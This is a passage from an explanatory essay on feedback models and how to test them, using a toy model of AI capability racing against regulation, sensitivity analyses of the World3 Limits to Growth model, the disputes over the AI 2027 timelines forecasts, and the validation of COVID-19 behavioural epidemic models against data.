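Faster growth leaves less time to respond. In this model, the gap can't settle if the delay is longer than 1/a years, however strong the response. That threshold is two years when a is 0.5, and 15 months when racing raises a to 0.8. If capability doubled every six months with no limit in place, the threshold would be less than nine months.

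### When capability appears to shrink

With a two-year delay, capability falls below its starting level by year 10 and becomes negative soon afterwards. This is an artefact of the equations, which treat growth and decline as the same process running in opposite directions. A government can withdraw AI systems or stop developers from training new ones, but researchers would still know how they built the old ones, and negative capability has no meaning.

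Modellers of supply chains deal with a similar problem. In *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, Sterman (2015) requires that a company's orders never fall below zero. If the company can cancel orders, the modeller should represent cancellations as a separate flow with its own rule, because cancelling has different costs and procedures from ordering. An AI model that lets capability in use fall likewise needs a separate flow for withdrawing systems, and someone has to decide who can order a withdrawal and how long it takes.

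The simplest fix is to let capability and the limit rise or stay constant but never fall. With a two-year delay, capability climbs to 8.4 and stays there. The swings disappear, but capability still ends up almost three times as high as with an instant response. If the limit can loosen again once it is ahead, capability stays at 8.4 for about four years and then resumes rising. In both versions, the delay's lasting effect is the capability that accumulates before the limit catches up.

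The repair also changes what the model implies about strong reactions. If capability can't fall, the stronger response is better: with a two-year delay, doubling b to 1.5 lowers the first peak from 8.4 to 4.4. But in the original equations, doubling b also reduces the longest tolerable delay from 1.5 years to about 0.9, so a modeller who relied on that formula alone would advise against the stronger response.

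Swings are more plausible when what society wants to control can go down. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, models people or programs that profit from behaviour punished by a regulator with out-of-date information. Past a critical delay, the share who misbehave starts to swing, though it always stays between 0 and 1. The critical delay is shorter when the regulator responds more sharply.

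Itkin also simulated 240 agents. When the agents reacted at once to any lull in punishment, the system was completely stable if the regulator acted without delay, but 96% of runs had large swings if it acted eight steps late. Agents that ignored the regulator never produced such swings, however long the delay. For an AI model, this suggests checking whether developers would exploit weak enforcement, since a late regulator alone isn't enough to cause the swings. Itkin calls the basic equations "a caricature, not a forecast", and the same applies to the two-stock model.

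### Racing and delay together

A static forecast could include racing and slow regulation as separate terms. The small model shows how such a forecast can go wrong if the forecaster treats their effects as independent. The table gives the highest capability reached within ten years, with b at 0.75.

| | No delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| No racing (a = 0.5) | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Racing (a = 0.8) | 11.4 | About 700 |

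Racing alone multiplies the result by four, and the delay alone multiplies it by three. A forecaster who combined these would expect both together to multiply it by twelve, giving about 34. The simulation gives about 700, roughly twenty times that, because capability grows faster during the years when nothing restrains it. The reason for the interaction is sound, but its size is unreliable because capability would probably run into another obstacle, such as a shortage of chips, long before reaching 700.

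A forecaster could capture this interaction with conditional probabilities, by asking separately about a world with both racing and slow regulation. But nothing in a list of probabilities shows that this combination needs its own question, and the forecaster would still have to guess the answer. In the simulation, the interaction follows from assumptions the forecaster has already made.

### What the small model assumes

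The limit in this model responds to the true gap, as if governments knew exactly how far AI was ahead of them. If they see only half of the gap, a response of 0.75 to what they see is a response of 0.375 to the real gap, which is below a. Capability then reaches 11 after ten years instead of 2.8, almost the same as with the racing response. This is a reason to keep the perception layer that the team put between reality and response.

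The model also holds a and b constant, although the research loop and its bottlenecks would change a, and accidents and lobbying would change b.

The model also has the limit grow in proportion to the gap, however large the gap becomes. Real regulators have limited staff, and legislatures can pass only so many laws. Suppose the limit can rise by at most 0.6 a year, with a at 0.5, b at 0.75 and no delay. If the gap starts at 1, it shrinks, and capability levels off at about 3.2. If it starts at 1.5, uncontrolled growth adds 0.75 in the first year even before compounding, which is more than the 0.6 the limit can rise, and capability passes 50 within ten years. Because a and b are the same in both cases, comparing them is no longer enough to predict the outcome.

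*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar result for a contest between attackers and defenders. Its two stocks are the attacker's capability and the defender's preventive measures, and the defender's stock can't go below zero. The defender's investment contains the danger on one side of a boundary, while the attacker's capability grows unchecked on the other. The team's finding that starting capacity affects only the scale of the graph is therefore a property of very simple equations, and modellers shouldn't expect it to hold in a more realistic model. If a boundary like this exists for AI, the same regulatory effort could work if it began early but fail if it began late.

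Finally, capability in the small model has no units, so a peak of 8.4 doesn't correspond to any particular danger. A modeller would have to link each level of capability to a hazard before the model could produce a probability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes such links. Its capability scale runs from 0, AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Development at full speed takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1. As in Gan's model of three racing labs, a stock of safety knowledge reduces the hazard.

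With these units, Gan can test whether a regulator could keep the hazard to no more than about 1% a month with a delay of no more than 12 months. At the top of the scale, the hazard without safety research would be about 57 times that ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Even with all of a lab's computing power, that would take at least 17.2 months at the assumed productivity of safety research. The lab has 30 months in total, so if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both limits. The inputs are again the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. But a critic can dispute the figure of 2.9 months per halving, and could one day test it, whereas a b of 0.75 doesn't refer to anything measurable.

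## Testing how much the results depend on the assumptions

Nobody has measured how strongly society responds when AI advances faster than its safeguards, so a modeller who sets that strength to 0.75 is guessing. Sensitivity analysis means varying guesses like this one to see how much the results change. There are three main ways to do it.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
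| Change one parameter | Which inputs matter most near the best guess | Combinations of errors, and thresholds further away |
| Change many parameters at once | The range of results, and inputs that matter only together | Values outside the chosen ranges, and errors that go together |
| Change the structure | Whether a result depends on a loop, delay or curve the modeller chose | Structures nobody thought of |

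### Testing the two-stock model

In the two-stock model, a is how fast uncontrolled capability produces more capability, b is how strongly society responds, and the gap between capability and its limit starts at 1. To turn the gap into a probability, suppose the yearly hazard is 0.02 times the gap. The gap changes continuously, so the total risk is

risk = 1 − e^(−0.02 × A)

where A is the gap added up over time (a gap of 3 that lasts two years adds 6). With a at 0.5, the ten-year risk is 59% if b is 0.25, 18% if b is 0.5, and 7% if b is 0.75.

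With the other parameters fixed, moving b by 10% in either direction from 0.5 gives a risk of 15% to 23% over ten years and 22% to 50% over twenty. The range widens because a small error in a growth rate compounds. Moving the hazard factor of 0.02 by 10% gives only 16% to 20% over ten years. If both parameters were equally well known, b would therefore be the more important one to research. But if the hazard factor could be wrong by a factor of ten, the ten-year risk could be anywhere from 2% to 86%. A modeller should therefore vary each input by as much as it could plausibly be wrong, not by the same percentage.

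Testing only small changes to an assumption can also miss a threshold. In the version where regulators can raise the limit by at most 0.6 a year and b is 0.75, changing the starting gap by 10% gives a ten-year risk of 7% to 10%. Making the gap 50% larger gives a risk of 87%, because regulators can then never catch up.

Changing several parameters together shows how they interact. Raising b from 0.5 to 0.55 lowers the ten-year risk by about 4 percentage points when a is 0.5, but by 13 points when racing has raised a to 0.8. Modelers usually explore such combinations with a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model thousands of times, drawing every parameter at random each time.

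The modeller also has to decide whether the errors are related. Suppose a and b both average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 5%. If they vary independently, 95% of runs have a ten-year risk between 13% and 25%. If one is always too high when the other is too low, the range widens to between 12% and 29%. If they rise and fall together, perhaps because faster progress alarms people more, the risk is 18% in every run. Modellers can easily overlook the assumption of independence because it is usually a default in the code.

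In the last test, the modeller changes the equations, trying one version in which the hazard rises with the square of the gap and another in which society takes two years to respond.

| b | Ten-year risk, original model | Hazard rises with the square of the gap | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 59% | Over 99% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 18% | 68% |
| 0.75 | 7% | 4% | 26% |

With b at 0.5, adding the delay raises the risk by 50 points, far more than the 10% changes in b did. No amount of random sampling would have found this, since the original model has no delay to vary. (The delayed version doesn't let capability fall, for the reasons given earlier.)

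### What 10% did to World3

The World3 team tested their model mostly by changing parameters by hand and looking at the graphs. Vermeulen and De Jongh (1976), in *Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model*, were more systematic. They changed each parameter by a small percentage, compared the effects on the main outputs, and then changed the most influential parameters together. They found that changing three parameters by 10% each in 1975 was enough to avert the population collapse.

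One of their combinations raised the amount of capital industry needs per unit of output, raised the share of output that people consume, and shortened the life of machines. All three changes slow the reinforcing loop in which factories produce more factories. In World3, a unit of yearly output needs three units of capital, people consume 43% of output, and machines last 14 years. Suppose farms and services take another 22%, which leaves 35% for new machines. Then

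growth of industrial capital = 35% / 3 − 1/14 = 11.7% − 7.1%, or about 4.5% a year

With the three changes, the same calculation gives capital growth of 30.7% / 3.3 − 1/12.6, or about 1.4% a year. Capital doubles every 50 years instead of every 16. Growth is the small difference between two larger numbers, so modest errors in either can produce a large error in growth. The term a − b in the AI model is sensitive to errors for the same reason.

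Critics dismissed World3 because of such results. Austin and Cottler, who ran a similar parameter study in 1977, argued that the output of a model this sensitive is of "little practical interest".

### A million runs of World3

Four decades later, Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019), in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*, varied all of World3's parameters at once. They rewrote the model, checked that it reproduced the published standard run, and ran it a million times with randomly drawn inputs. Where possible, they used the World3 team's data to calculate how much each input should vary. Where there was too little data, they assigned a standard deviation of 15% to 20% to a parameter based on intuition or one source, and as little as 5% to one with at least three sources.

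| Output | Largest standard deviation, as a multiple of the 1970 value |
|---|---|
| Population | 0.43 |
| Industrial output per person | 0.54 |
| Share of resources remaining | 0.20 |
| Persistent pollution | 3.6 |

For population, 0.43 means about 1.5 billion people, in a model whose standard run peaks at seven billion. The middle 90% of runs span 3.76 billion people in 2030, which is too wide a range for planning food supplies.

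But Heath and colleagues report that more than 95% of runs had nearly the same shape as the standard run, with growth followed by decline. In two of the 100 runs they plotted individually, population rose slowly throughout.

Part of the evidence for the common shape is a set of percentile lines, which show, for example, the population that 25% of runs fall below in each year. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each line joins different runs at different dates and can rise and fall smoothly even if many individual runs don't. A count of the runs in which population drops by at least a quarter from its peak would be stronger evidence.

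This result is compatible with the one from 1976. If 10% is one standard deviation for each of the three industrial parameters, only about one random run in 250 changes all three by at least 10% in the direction that slows growth. A run without collapse can therefore have assumptions close to those of the standard run and still be rare in the sample. Such runs would be less rare if the three parameters tended to move together, but Heath and colleagues assumed all the parameters were independent.

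The changes in the 1976 study took effect in 1975, as a new policy might, while the draws in the 2019 study stayed fixed for the whole run. The million runs therefore don't include a society that changes its behaviour partway through.

### How each side could claim support

A critic could say that a forecast of global collapse is worthless if three 10% changes prevent the collapse. A defender could reply that the team had never claimed to predict dates or quantities, and that growth followed by decline still appeared in almost every random draw. The defender could even cite the 1976 result in support of the team's recommendation to limit the growth of capital, because the combination above slows industrial growth.

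Both arguments are partly right. World3's sensitivity to three parameters is a good reason to distrust its numbers, and it also shows where a policy might be effective. But a sensitive parameter is useful to a policymaker only if someone can change it. People can choose to consume more and invest less, but they can't simply decide how much capital a steelworks needs.

Later French work tried to replace this argument with more objective tools. *Validity and robustness of system dynamics global models* (Du Plessix, 2021) describes two. The Morris method changes one parameter at a time from many random starting points. If a parameter's effect is large on average, the parameter matters. If the effect varies a lot between starting points, the parameter either acts nonlinearly or interacts with others, but the method can't distinguish between these. The Sobol method estimates how much of the variation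 in the output comes from each parameter alone and how much from its interactions, but it needs far more runs.

The list of influential parameters included all three from the industrial combination above, so the early researchers had picked important ones. It also included desired family size, life expectancy, the share of farmland harvested and the delay before pollution does harm. But Jochaud Du Plessix, Fenet and Longaretti (2021) write in *Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model* that early analyses, particularly the 1976 one, reached some incorrect conclusions because they assessed the parameters too generically.

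Du Plessix also examined which feedback loops drive the model at each stage, by measuring how a small change in a loop's strength alters the model's behaviour. Du Plessix concluded that the World3 team had explained their model's dynamics correctly. That answers critics who thought the team didn't understand their own program, but not those who doubted its assumptions.

None of these studies tested the omissions that Nordhaus and the Sussex group objected to most, such as continuing technical progress. Even a million runs of one structure, though a thorough test of its parameters, don't test what it leaves out. Heath and colleagues admit that World3 has no separate sector for renewable resources, which makes some kind of collapse almost certain, and that errors in the structure could matter more than errors in the parameters.

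### The curve in the AI 2027 timelines model

AI forecasting had a similar dispute in 2025. That April, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI research becomes automated and AI then becomes superintelligent within a few years. A timelines model supported the scenario's timing by estimating when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

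The simpler version of the model extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and an AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, here 80%. The model starts from a horizon of 15 minutes, and its central estimate is that the next doubling takes 4.5 months. It gives substantial weight to two curves, one in which every doubling takes equally long and one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table compares these curves before the model adds any speedup from AI helping with research.

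| Time horizon reached | Doublings | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5 | 23 months | 18 months |
| 256 hours (about six working weeks) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| About 126 working years | 20 | 90 months | 40 months |
| Infinite | | Never | 45 months |

The curves differ by only four or five months after five doublings, so a few noisy measurements are hardly enough to tell them apart. After twenty doublings, they differ by more than four years.

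In June 2025, a physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the model. On the shrinking curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, so the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, even if it starts at a few nanoseconds. The original model also fixed this 10% with no uncertainty, although few numbers affected the result more. Titotal then fitted two different accelerating curves closely to METR's eleven data points. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

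In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025), the AI 2027 team agreed that many curves fit the data but defended the accelerating one. By METR's definition, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. The team argued that if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of progress, the curve must eventually bend upwards. They also argued that anyone who starts the curve from a lower horizon should assume a longer doubling time too, which delays the date when the horizon becomes infinite.

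These are reasonable arguments for some acceleration, but they don't show when it begins or how fast it is. Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, wrote in the reply that he intuitively expected substantial acceleration at tasks that take weeks to months, and that the chosen curve was too aggressive for shorter tasks. He had not found a better curve that was similarly simple.

The critique also exposed a programming error. The model assumed that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. Halfway between those two points, the code gave a speedup of 3.06, but Lifland had intended 1.87. Correcting this error alone moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few of the team's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance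 of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

The reply's main defence of the model is that people have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. This is persuasive when readers can see how much of the answer comes from intuition. The original write-up made that hard to see, and the team later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on judgement.

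### The revisions since

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released later that month, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, and attributed more of the shift to better modelling than to new evidence. About two years of one five-year shift came from a smaller effect of AI on research before full coding automation, and another year came from including the computing power that experiments need. The results still depended heavily on the curve. When Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's head, replaced the accelerating curve with equal doublings and kept his other settings, his date moved five years later, to 2034.

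*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) notes that changing how quickly time-horizon doublings get easier could move the AI Futures Project's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa of METR built an alternative with a different structure. It has 8 parameters instead of 33, doesn't use time horizons, and assumes that AI never automates research completely. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032, which is some evidence that the broad forecast doesn't depend on the disputed time-horizon curve. But Kwa based the model on the AI Futures Project's and took many parameter values from existing models, so it may share their mistakes.

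New measurements then began to affect the forecasts more. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's measurements had led both to assume that AI time horizons were doubling faster. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. That change shows how hard it is to separate judgement from the evidence that prompts it.

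In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that disagreement over the shape of the curve can lead to vastly different predictions. They added two other ways to estimate when coding will be automated, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. For the first, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed doubled every five months, and that automated coding corresponds to a twentyfold speedup. On these figures, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months.

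All three methods gave similar dates. The AI Futures Project called this somewhat encouraging but acknowledged that its forecasters might have subconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. The methods also share the rest of the model, so their forecasts are not independent.

In the latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They changed their minds because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

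This time a measurement changed the forecast, but that measurement also depends on assumptions. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the test questions are gave values from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

### Robust patterns and robust numbers

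A result is robust if it survives plausible changes to the assumptions. A pattern can be robust even if the exact numbers change. In the table of ten-year risks from the two-stock model, a stronger response lowers the risk in every column, but when b is 0.5, the risk is 18% in two columns and 68% in the third. World3 still showed growth and decline after most changes to its parameters, but its population figures varied by billions. Kwa thinks any reasonable timelines model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it, but the predicted year differs between models.

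Calling a pattern "robust" means little unless the modeller lists what was varied. The modeller should define the pattern precisely enough to count the runs that show it, then report their share, the range tried for each parameter, and every alternative structure tried. The most useful addition is the smallest plausible change that makes the pattern disappear. For World3, that would mean reporting the three 10% changes alongside the 95% share of similar runs. That share depends on the chosen ranges and assumes that the structure is right, so it is not the probability that the real world will follow the pattern.

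A modeller who reports a number should give a range, name the inputs responsible for most of that range, and keep results from different model structures separate. The original AI model gives 18% and the delayed version gives 68%. Averaging them gives 43%, which describes neither result and hides that the difference comes from a delay someone could investigate. An average is appropriate only if the modeller can defend a probability for each structure, and even then readers need to see both results.

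A policymaker may also need to know which parameter values keep the risk below a chosen threshold. Suppose a government wants the ten-year risk below 10%. In the original two-stock model, b, the strength of the response, has to be at least 0.65. With a two-year delay, it has to be nearly 2.5, so a government that can't respond almost four times as strongly would have to respond sooner.

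## Checking a feedback model against events

A modeller has to compare a model with events to find out whether its assumptions are true, which sensitivity analysis can't show. Calibration means choosing parameter values so that a model's output fits past data. Validation means testing whether the model can be trusted for a stated purpose, especially against data its builders didn't use. The clearest case of a feedback model passing such a test comes from COVID-19.

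### A model in which people react to deaths

From April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected forecasts of COVID-19 deaths from dozens of research teams. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) analysed 490,210 of them, made by 61 models over about a year for up to 20 weeks ahead. Up to four or five weeks ahead, models that fitted curves to recent data did better than simulations of infection, unless the simulation's builders had reset its starting numbers to match the latest reports. Further ahead, the simulations did better whether or not their starting numbers had been reset.

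Several of the best long-range models also allowed for changes in policy or behaviour. In one, restrictions began when deaths in an area passed eight per million people per day. The link between this feature and accuracy could be a coincidence, so Rahmandad and colleagues built a very simple model, SEIRb, and tested each feature by removing it.

SEIRb has the four stocks of a standard epidemic model: people who are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and removed (recovered or dead). Its addition is a transmission rate that falls as people become more afraid:

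transmission rate = β₀ × w / (1 + α × f)^γ

Here β₀ is the rate without precautions, w adjusts for the weather, and f is the risk people perceive, which follows recent deaths per person after a delay. The numbers α and γ set how strongly people respond. The team fitted β₀, α and γ for each state, along with the fatality rate and two delays. It used two delays because people may take precautions faster than they drop them.

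Ignoring immunity and the weather, suppose each infected person would infect 2.5 others if nobody took precautions. Let γ be 1, and let precautions halve transmission when people perceive 5 deaths per million a day. At that level each infected person still infects 1.25 others, so deaths keep rising. At 7.5 deaths per million a day, each infects one other, and the epidemic stops growing. But perceptions lag, so deaths overshoot this level before people are careful enough to bring them down. As deaths fall, people relax and another wave begins.

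This balancing loop also explains why a naive forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level beat many of the 61 models. The loop keeps pulling the number of people each case infects back towards one, and when that number is one, the death rate hardly changes.

Rahmandad and colleagues ran SEIRb for 46 successive weekly forecast dates in 53 states and territories, each time using only data up to the day before. They compared its forecasts with the median of all the models' forecasts, which is usually hard to beat.

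| Version of SEIRb | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete | Beat the median forecast, and ranked second among individual models beyond five weeks |
| Without the behavioural loop | Did much worse than the median forecast and most individual models |
| Without resetting to the latest data | Did worse up to about eight weeks ahead, then about as well |
| Without the weather | Did worse, mainly at longer range |

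SEIRb's forecasts remained informative for the full 20 weeks, although the best models' advantage over the naive forecast stopped growing after about 12 weeks. US deaths peaked in April and August 2020 and again in January 2021, so 20 weeks is roughly one wave. The result is therefore good evidence that such models can forecast about one turn of a feedback loop ahead, but little evidence about whether they can forecast several.

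The team also built SEIRb after the events it forecast. They tried to make the comparison fair but thought hindsight had probably helped them. The forecasts stop in March 2021, before the Delta variant and before vaccination had much effect on deaths.

### When adding the loop didn't help

In *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, Hong, Das and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in four states. They fitted a model with a behavioural loop to 120 days of data, then compared its forecasts with those of the same model without the loop.

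| State | Change in error from adding the loop, 60 days ahead | 90 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | −56% | −42% |
| California | −47% | −31% |
| Texas | −34% | −50% |
| Colorado | −5% | +6% |

In Colorado, where the team had assumed a stronger winter effect because of the colder climate, the model produced a second wave from the seasons alone, so the loop added little. Whether a loop improves a forecast therefore depends on what else is in the model. The table also covers only one forecast date per state. Rahmandad and colleagues warn that comparisons over a few dozen data points can mislead and that reliable ones need thousands.

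How the modeller represents a reaction also matters. In *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025) tested three methods on the first wave in nine places, from London to Jakarta. One used Google's mobility data and assumed that people's movements would stay the same for the next four weeks. The other two calculated behaviour inside the model. The table compares each method with a baseline that repeats the last known number of deaths.

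| How behaviour enters the model | Median error, baseline = 1 | Forecasts that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible people move into and out of a cautious group as deaths change | 0.64 | Nearly 70% |
| Mobility data | 0.67 | 60% |
| A formula cuts infections as reported deaths rise | 0.83 | 58% |

The formula in the bottom row resembles SEIRb's, but it did significantly worse than the baseline in Rio de Janeiro. The mobility model did significantly worse than the baseline in Bogotá. People there began staying at home early in 2020, when governments around the world announced emergency measures, but cases and deaths later rose.

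The three models fitted past deaths about equally well in some places but implied different values of R, the number of people each early case infected. In Santiago de Chile, R was 4.2 in the mobility model and 1.9 and 1.8 in the two feedback models. In a simple epidemic model with no precautions, an outbreak stops growing once a share 1 − 1/R of people are immune, which is 76% if R is 4.2 and 47% if R is 1.9. The models would therefore have supported very different advice about whether Santiago could safely reopen.

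Most modellers don't test their forecasts. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 review of COVID-19 models with endogenous behaviour, in which 68% of studies calibrated their models to data but only 25% compared forecasts with what happened.

### World3 against fifty years of data

World3's builders fitted it to the years 1900 to 1970, so anything later is new data for the original model. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) compared the model with data from 1970 to 2000 on eight variables: population, birth rate, death rate, remaining resources, pollution, and food, services and industrial output per person. For each, Turner calculated the typical gap between model and data (the root mean square deviation) and divided it by the average of the data. The standard run, which ends in collapse, was within 20% on everything except the death rate. It fit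 the data much better than a run with many new technologies and a run in which people also stabilise population and industry.

That is a success for a model from 1972, but the test was fairly easy. Population fitted well partly because errors in the birth and death rates cancelled out, which weakens Turner's argument that a serious flaw in one part of World3 would spread and show up elsewhere. The two runs that fitted badly assumed technologies and policies that the world didn't adopt, so their failure is weak evidence that the standard run has the right structure. Turner also compared World3's runs only with one another, and not with a naive forecast like the one the COVID-19 researchers used as a baseline. The equivalent here would be to extend the trends from before 1970.

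*Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst 2020), a Harvard thesis, repeated the exercise with data available in 2019 and the 2004 version of World3. (The journal version was published in 2021 under the name Gaya Herrington.) The thesis added two variables, human welfare and the ecological footprint, and counted how often each of four runs fitted best. With one borderline exception, a run qualified only if it was within 20% of the data in value and within 50% in rate of change.

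| Run | How growth ends | Variables on which it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual (the standard run) | Collapse, as resources run short | 4 |
| Twice the resources | Collapse, from pollution | 6 |
| Twice the resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Milder decline, from the rising cost of technology | 7 |
| The same, plus changed social priorities | Population and welfare stabilise | 3 |

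A tie counts for every run involved. Two of the ten variables had no qualifying run. The standard run came first in Turner's comparison but third in this one.

The run's levels were still within about 20% of at least one data series for all ten variables, but its rate of change was off by more than 50% for six of them. For food per person, welfare and the death rate, the run and the data were moving in opposite directions. Rates of change are noisy, and Branderhorst warns that one more year of data could change some of them. Still, collapse means that growth turns into decline, so a good match in levels is weak support for a forecast of collapse when the directions don't match.

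*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) changed the model instead of choosing among its runs. A computer adjusted 35 parameters one at a time to fit the model to eight data series, most of them fifty years long. The weighted average error fell by 18%, from 0.332 to 0.272.

| Variable | Error in the standard run | Error after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.02 | 0.02 |
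| Industrial output | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Pollution | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Services per person | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Food per person | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Resources | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Human welfare | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The refitted model still collapses, between 2024 and 2030, because resources run short. Some of its new parameter values are hard to believe. The delay before pollution does harm rises from 20 years to more than 110, and the share of working-age people in the labour force rises from 75% to an impossible 102%.

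Eight smooth series can't determine 35 parameters. Turner observes that the data mostly follow simple curves. Three numbers can describe such a curve's level, slope and bend, so eight curves supply about 24 numbers, and many different sets of parameters could fit them equally well. Nebel and colleagues found that their parameter search gave different results when they changed its starting values or the weights on the data. All of their versions of the model projected collapse, but they shared World3's structure.

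### Why the runs look alike until about 2020

While an economy is far from its limits, the reinforcing loops that drive growth determine almost everything a statistician can measure. The balancing loops that would stop growth are still weak, so data from this period contain little information about them.

According to Turner, World3 assumes that mining takes 5% of industrial capital until nearly half of all resources are gone. The share then climbs steeply, to 60% when a quarter of the resources remain. This climb causes the collapse in the standard run. A modeller could make it gentler, or remove it, without changing anything in the model before the halfway point, so data from before that point would fit all these versions equally well.

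Nobody knows how close the halfway point is. Using low and high estimates of how much fossil fuel the world originally had, Turner calculated that between 76% and 91% remained in 2000. The run with many new technologies closely matched the high figure, and the standard run was only about 5% below the low one.

Branderhorst had the same difficulty with the two runs that fitted best. One ends in a sharp decline and the other in a mild one, but they hardly differ before 2020, so more accurate data up to 2019 would not have helped much. Only data from later years, or direct evidence about pollution damage and the cost of new technology, could distinguish them.

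### What happened to the predicted peak

Nebel and colleagues' model projected that industrial output would peak at about the time they published, in late 2023. Warm (2026) reran the model in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* and got the same graph, in which output slumps by 2025 at the latest. Warm is sympathetic to the model but reports that no such slump occurred.

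World output has in fact kept growing. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organisation, reports that manufacturing grew by 2.9% in 2024, much faster than population. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Industrial Production Picked Up in 2026Q1* (Gweder and Silungwe, 2026) found growth of 0.5% in that quarter, with every region contributing. A survey by S&P Global (2026) found that factory output grew in the second quarter at its fastest rate in five years.

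Warm blames the pandemic for distorting the data behind the refit. Warm raised the initial stock of resources by 19% so that the model's industrial output followed world vehicle production, which moved the peak to about now. Warm also tried other values for the resource stock and found that vehicle production so far is compatible with all three values.

The recalibrated model put the peak too early, but the collapse it predicts is not yet refuted, because its window runs to 2030. Nebel and colleagues had also warned against relying on the timing of the peak. However, a modeller who can explain each missed date by raising the assumed resource stock will never have to give up the model. A fairer test would fix the resource stock now and name a result that would count against the model, such as higher industrial output per person in 2035 than in 2025.

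### The same problem in the two-stock model

The small AI model from earlier has the same weakness. If uncontrolled capability grows at a rate of a = 0.5, a society with b = 0.45 responds slightly too weakly, while one with b = 0.55 responds slightly more strongly than it needs to.

| Years of data | Capability if b is 0.45 | Capability if b is 0.55 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.49 | 1.7% |
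| 3 | 2.62 | 2.39 | 9% |
| 5 | 3.84 | 3.21 | 20% |
| 10 | 7.49 | 4.93 | 52% |

With the hazard used earlier, the twenty-year risk is 50% in the first society and 22% in the second. If a capability index could be 10% too high or too low, an observer using it still couldn't tell the two societies apart after five years.

Early capability data reveal a but hardly anything about b. At the start, capability grows by a times the gap, which is the same in both societies. The strength of the response affects capability only after the limit has had time to rise.

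Measuring the response itself is much more informative. After one year the limit is 0.46 in one society and 0.54 in the other, a difference of 16%, almost ten times the difference in capability. A modeller with a small budget for data should therefore spend it on tracking what regulators and safety teams are doing before buying a more precise measure of AI progress. But even this can't distinguish the two societies if they take two years to respond, because they are identical until then.

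### Why COVID-19 was easier to test than AI

| | COVID-19 in the United States | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Deaths, with new figures every week | A catastrophe that has never happened |
| Separate histories | 53 states and territories | One, shared by a few leading developers |
| Turns of the loop | Three waves within a year | Part of one |
| What people react to | Reported deaths | Incidents, some of which companies may never disclose |

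The number of times a feedback loop repeats may matter most. Each wave of COVID-19 showed again how people behaved when deaths rose and when they fell. At the speed of California's AI safety law, the legislative loop would repeat only three or four times in a decade, and AI would change a great deal between repetitions.

Testing a model against events in several places adds less evidence than it would if the places were independent. Rahmandad and colleagues note that epidemics in different states were connected, so a model that got one national peak right by luck would score well in many states at once. The problem is greater for AI. California, Illinois and New York have each passed an AI safety law, but their legislators read the same news and can copy one another's bills.

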